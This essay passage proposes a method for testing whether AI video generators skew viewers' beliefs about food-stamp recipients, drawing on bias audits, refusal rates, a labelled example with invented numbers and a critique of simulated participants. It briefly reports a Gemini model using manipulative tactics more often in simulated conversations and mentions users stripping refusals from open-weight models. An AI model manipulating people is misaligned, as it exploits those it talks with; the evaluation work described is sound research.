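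Hackenburg and colleagues also measured agreement with political opinions, which can stay the same while viewers raise their estimates of how many recipients cheat. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society, and they designed their experiments to detect low-level effects, but each participant had only one conversation with one model.

### What bias audits count

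Audits of generators examine many outputs at once. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), Sun, Saxon and colleagues made 3,660 short videos with OpenAI's Sora, including 30 for each of 17 occupations. Software converted each video into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar-looking videos. The team then measured whether the videos for each occupation were closer to videos of White people or Black people, and whether they were closer to videos of men or women.

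Across occupations, these scores correlated with the real share of workers who are White (r = 0.83) and who are men (r = 0.93). Sora could still show the wrong shares, though. If the true shares in three occupations were 10%, 20% and 30%, and a generator showed 40%, 50% and 60%, the correlation would be perfect even though every figure was 30 percentage points too high. To compare a generator with official records, auditors have to count the people it shows.

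The same audit found that videos of White people were closer to pleasant images than videos of Black people were (d = 1.13), but the difference between White and Black women was small and not significant (d = 0.24). An audit of race alone would have missed the smaller difference among women, which matters for clips that mostly show Black women.

IMPLICIT-Bench, the image test by Dai and colleagues, does count what pictures show. When a prompt left a trait open, the generator Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and its opposite in 5%. The stereotype rate is high partly because the team kept only the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, in which the generator leaned towards the stereotype. Both rates also depend on the AI judge, and a second judge put them at 37% and 3.5%, mainly because it classified more pictures as showing neither.

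Even an accurate count doesn't show how beliefs will change. Suppose 60% of a generator's clips of benefit recipients show them out of work. A viewer who thought the real share was 30% might raise her estimate, one who thought it was 80% might lower it, and one who thinks the clips are fake might ignore them. The experiments with pictures of financial managers show that skewed output can influence people, but measuring how much requires asking people what they believe.

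### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal. It combines an audit with an experiment on viewers and uses the same trait as the mock-feed design, having no earnings from work, which is true of 46% of SNAP households with children.

Testers begin by checking what the generator produces by default. They write about forty everyday prompts that don't mention work, such as "a parent on food stamps describes a normal weekday", and make ten clips from each. Clips from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so forty prompts are more informative than one prompt used 400 times. People who don't know which model made each clip record whether the parent says that anyone at home works. Clips that never mention work go in a separate category. Among the rest, testers compare the share in which someone works with the official figure of 46%.

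Next, testers ask for demeaning clips, such as parents boasting about not working, first one at a time and then fifty at once. They record how often the generator refuses, complies or makes something else. A refusal rate can look more reassuring than it is. If a generator refuses 60% of requests at random, a user needs 2.5 attempts per clip on average and has a 92% chance of success within five. That hardly slows someone whose software sends the requests automatically, and blocking their account after several such requests would slow them more.

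Testers should also make neutral and favourable requests, because a generator could avoid producing demeaning clips by refusing to show poor people at all. In the IMPLICIT-Bench tests, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of neutral requests, mostly those about race, religion or profession.

The third step is to measure how varied and believable the clips are. Testers can sort 100 clips by story and calculate the effective number of stories,

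effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of each story)

If half the clips tell one story and five other stories have a tenth each, the squared shares sum to 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of stories is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3, although there are six. To measure believability, testers mix the clips with videos of real recipients and ask viewers which people exist.

The fourth step is an experiment that uses a random sample of the clips, because choosing the most striking ones would exaggerate the effect. Participants see twenty clips in a mock feed and then estimate how many of 1,000 households have no earnings. One group sees the default clips, another sees the demeaning clips and a third sees only neutral videos. The consent and debriefing safeguards described earlier matter most for the group that sees the demeaning clips.

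Testers then calculate the shift per dose, which is the difference between a group's average estimate and the neutral group's. They report it with a confidence interval that allows for differences between clips as well as between people. They shouldn't multiply the shift by the share of viewers who find the clips believable, because the average already includes sceptical viewers' answers, or by the refusal rate, because anyone can copy a clip without limit once it exists. They should publish both figures alongside the shift.

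Finally, testers repeat the procedure for each major new model and show the old model's clips again to new participants. Otherwise, they could confuse a change in the audience with a change in the generator. For example, if people have become more suspicious of AI video since the last test, a more persuasive generator might appear to shift beliefs no more than the old one did.

### An example with invented numbers

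Every result in this table is invented. Each group has 1,570 people, the neutral group's average estimate is 52%, and each shift has a standard error of 0.8 points.

| Invented result | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Default clips in which nobody works, among those that mention work (official share 46%) | 60% | 70% |
| Requests for demeaning clips that the model refuses | 75% | 60% |
| Average attempts needed per demeaning clip | 4 | 2.5 |
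| Effective number of stories in 100 demeaning clips | 3 | 12 |
| Viewers who think the person in a demeaning clip is real (70% for real clips) | 45% | 58% |
| Shift after 20 default clips, with 95% interval | 1.8 points (0.2 to 3.4) | 3.0 points (1.4 to 4.6) |
| Shift after 20 demeaning clips, with 95% interval | 4.0 points (2.4 to 5.6) | 6.0 points (4.4 to 7.6) |

People in the neutral group already overestimate the share of households without earnings by six points. The new model's default clips, generated without any request for a stereotype, raise the average estimate to 55%, which increases the error to nine points.

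The new model has the worse figure in every row, but the experiment doesn't show that its default clips shift beliefs more than the older model's. The difference for default clips is 1.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.8. The difference for demeaning clips is significant, at 2.0 points (0.4 to 3.6). The new model's demeaning clips are more varied and more believable, and either could explain the larger shift. Testers could find out which by showing another group clips from the new model that tell only three stories.

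Detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take at least 4,400 people per group. Alternatively, testers could repeat the experiment with new participants for each of six combinations of social group and trait. If the average difference were still 1.2 points, its standard error would fall to about 0.33 and its confidence interval would run from 0.6 to 1.8. This result would apply only to those six combinations, and one of them could still be much worse than the average.

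The shift applies only to the dose tested, so dividing it by twenty wouldn't give a reliable effect per clip. Adding a group that saw five clips would give a rough idea of how the shift varies with dose.

### Comparisons and thresholds

Comparing each model with the one before it shows whether a release makes things worse, but small increases can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any increase of up to one point, and five releases in a row each add 0.8 points. All five pass, but the last model's clips shift beliefs by four points more than the original model's. Comparing each release with the same old model as well would reveal the total increase.

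Real but selectively chosen clips are a better comparison for demeaning requests. Google's framework measures the extra harm from misuse against a world without generative AI, and people in that world could still film real recipients who don't work. If twenty such clips also raised estimates by six points, the new model's clips would be no more persuasive than real ones. This comparison doesn't justify a skewed default, though, because a user who asks for an ordinary recipient hasn't asked for a selective example.

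Developers also have to decide in advance which results they will act on. One rule would be to act only if the whole confidence interval is above one point. In the example, this rule would require action on the new model's default clips but not on the older model's. A stricter rule would be to act unless the whole interval is below two points, which would require action on both.

The first rule gives developers a reason to run small studies. With a quarter of the participants, the interval for the new model's default clips would run from about 0.1 to 5.9 points, so the developer could avoid acting by testing fewer people. Under the second rule, a developer whose model has little effect has a reason to run a large study. This stricter rule is reasonable for remedies that are easy to apply, such as changing the default, adding visible labels or limiting bulk requests. Withholding a model should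 require stronger evidence. The limits of one and two points are value judgements, and the public has an interest in where they are set.

Evaluations should test remedies too. Sun and colleagues added an instruction to their Sora prompts that was meant to reduce bias. It moved results towards the marginalised group in every case, including janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people. Dai and colleagues found that systems corrected pictures much better when told which stereotype to look for. The best methods then improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 when the system had to find the stereotype itself. An instruction to "avoid stereotypes" may therefore do little to reduce stereotyping in clips of SNAP recipients, or could make the clips less accurate.

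### Cost and who should run the test

The example has five groups, and adding a sixth that sees selected real clips brings the total to 9,420 people. That is slightly fewer than in Google DeepMind's experiments and about an eighth as many as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. At $4 per participant, another invented figure, the total would be about $38,000 for one trait and $226,000 for six. Staff would also have to check every clip and film the real recipients.

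A developer could save money by auditing every release and running the full human experiment only once a year and whenever the audit gets worse. The yearly experiment would guard against missing a model that has the same share of stereotyped clips as its predecessor but might be more influential because its people look more real.

Developers are best placed to do the audit because they can test a model before release and switch off its safeguards to see what someone who got around them could make. But they have an interest in finding a small effect, so an outside body should choose the sample of clips, run the human experiment and publish the result whatever it is. It should also keep some prompts secret so that developers can't train a model to do well on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could do this, since several of its researchers worked on Hackenburg and colleagues'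 study. Akbulut and colleagues have published their testing protocols, which other teams could adapt.

Models with downloadable weights need a stricter assessment. Users can remove the models' refusals after release, and the developer can't block an account it doesn't control. Testers should therefore ignore refusals and assume that anyone can make as many clips as they like.

### What developers cannot see

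A developer that runs its own video service can see the requests, so it would notice an account that asked for fifty clips of food stamp recipients in an afternoon, and it could count how many clips each account made about a group. After someone downloads a clip, the developer usually can't see where it goes, whether it keeps its label or how many people watch it. The platform that shows the clip knows the audience but may not know which model made the clip or what the prompt said.

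Developers and platforms could combine their records if developers put a durable hidden mark in each generated clip and platforms reported total views for each mark. They wouldn't need to share anyone's name or viewing history. Google could try this first, since it owns both the video generator Veo and YouTube. The totals would leave out clips from models that add no mark and copies in private messages. They also wouldn't show how many different people had watched, so developers would still need donated viewing histories.

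### Can simulated participants replace people?

Language models can simulate survey participants, which would cost far less and expose nobody to demeaning clips. This works only if the models respond to repeated messages as people do. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether models show the well-established human tendency to find a statement truer after seeing it repeatedly. Each simulated user scrolled through five feeds of four posts, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

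The effect of repetition depended on the model. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Google's Gemma and 1.01 in Alibaba's Qwen, but by only 0.10 in Meta's Llama, and it had no significant effect in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (−0.04). It raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more, which suggests that Qwen gave higher ratings to anything familiar. An evaluator might therefore conclude that repeated clips are powerful or harmless depending on whether they used Qwen or GPT-5-nano.

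Running more simulations wouldn't solve this. When Bouleimen and colleagues repeated the same simulation three times, the ratings were almost identical, even on a setting meant to make answers more random. A thousand runs of one model would therefore vary far less than the answers of a thousand people, and a confidence interval based on them would be far too narrow. All four models were small. Larger ones might behave more like people, but testers would need human results to know.

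Simulated viewers may also start with the wrong beliefs about groups. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people and two language models to predict how members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would interpret abstract art and inkblots. The researchers then used AI classifiers to identify which of two groups each prediction was about. The classifiers were right 57% to 79% of the time for people's predictions and 71% to 99.9% of the time for GPT-4o mini's. The models' stereotypes were starker than people's and didn't match how the groups had actually answered. This remained true even after the researchers trained the models on participants' responses.

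Interpreting inkblots is very different from estimating how many households have no earnings, but simulated participants are still a poor choice for a test of stereotypes because they may invent their own. Akbulut and colleagues also found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in conversations generated without people than in those with real participants.

Simulations could still help testers prepare, for example by finding confusing questions or predicting which clips will have unusually strong effects. If their predictions correlated at 0.7 with people's average responses to each clip, they would account for about half of the variation between clips, and testers could use them to balance the sets before recruiting anyone. The first human experiments would provide the data to check this correlation. Testers should check it again for each new generator, because a simulation that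 predicted responses to last year's clips may fail on more realistic ones.
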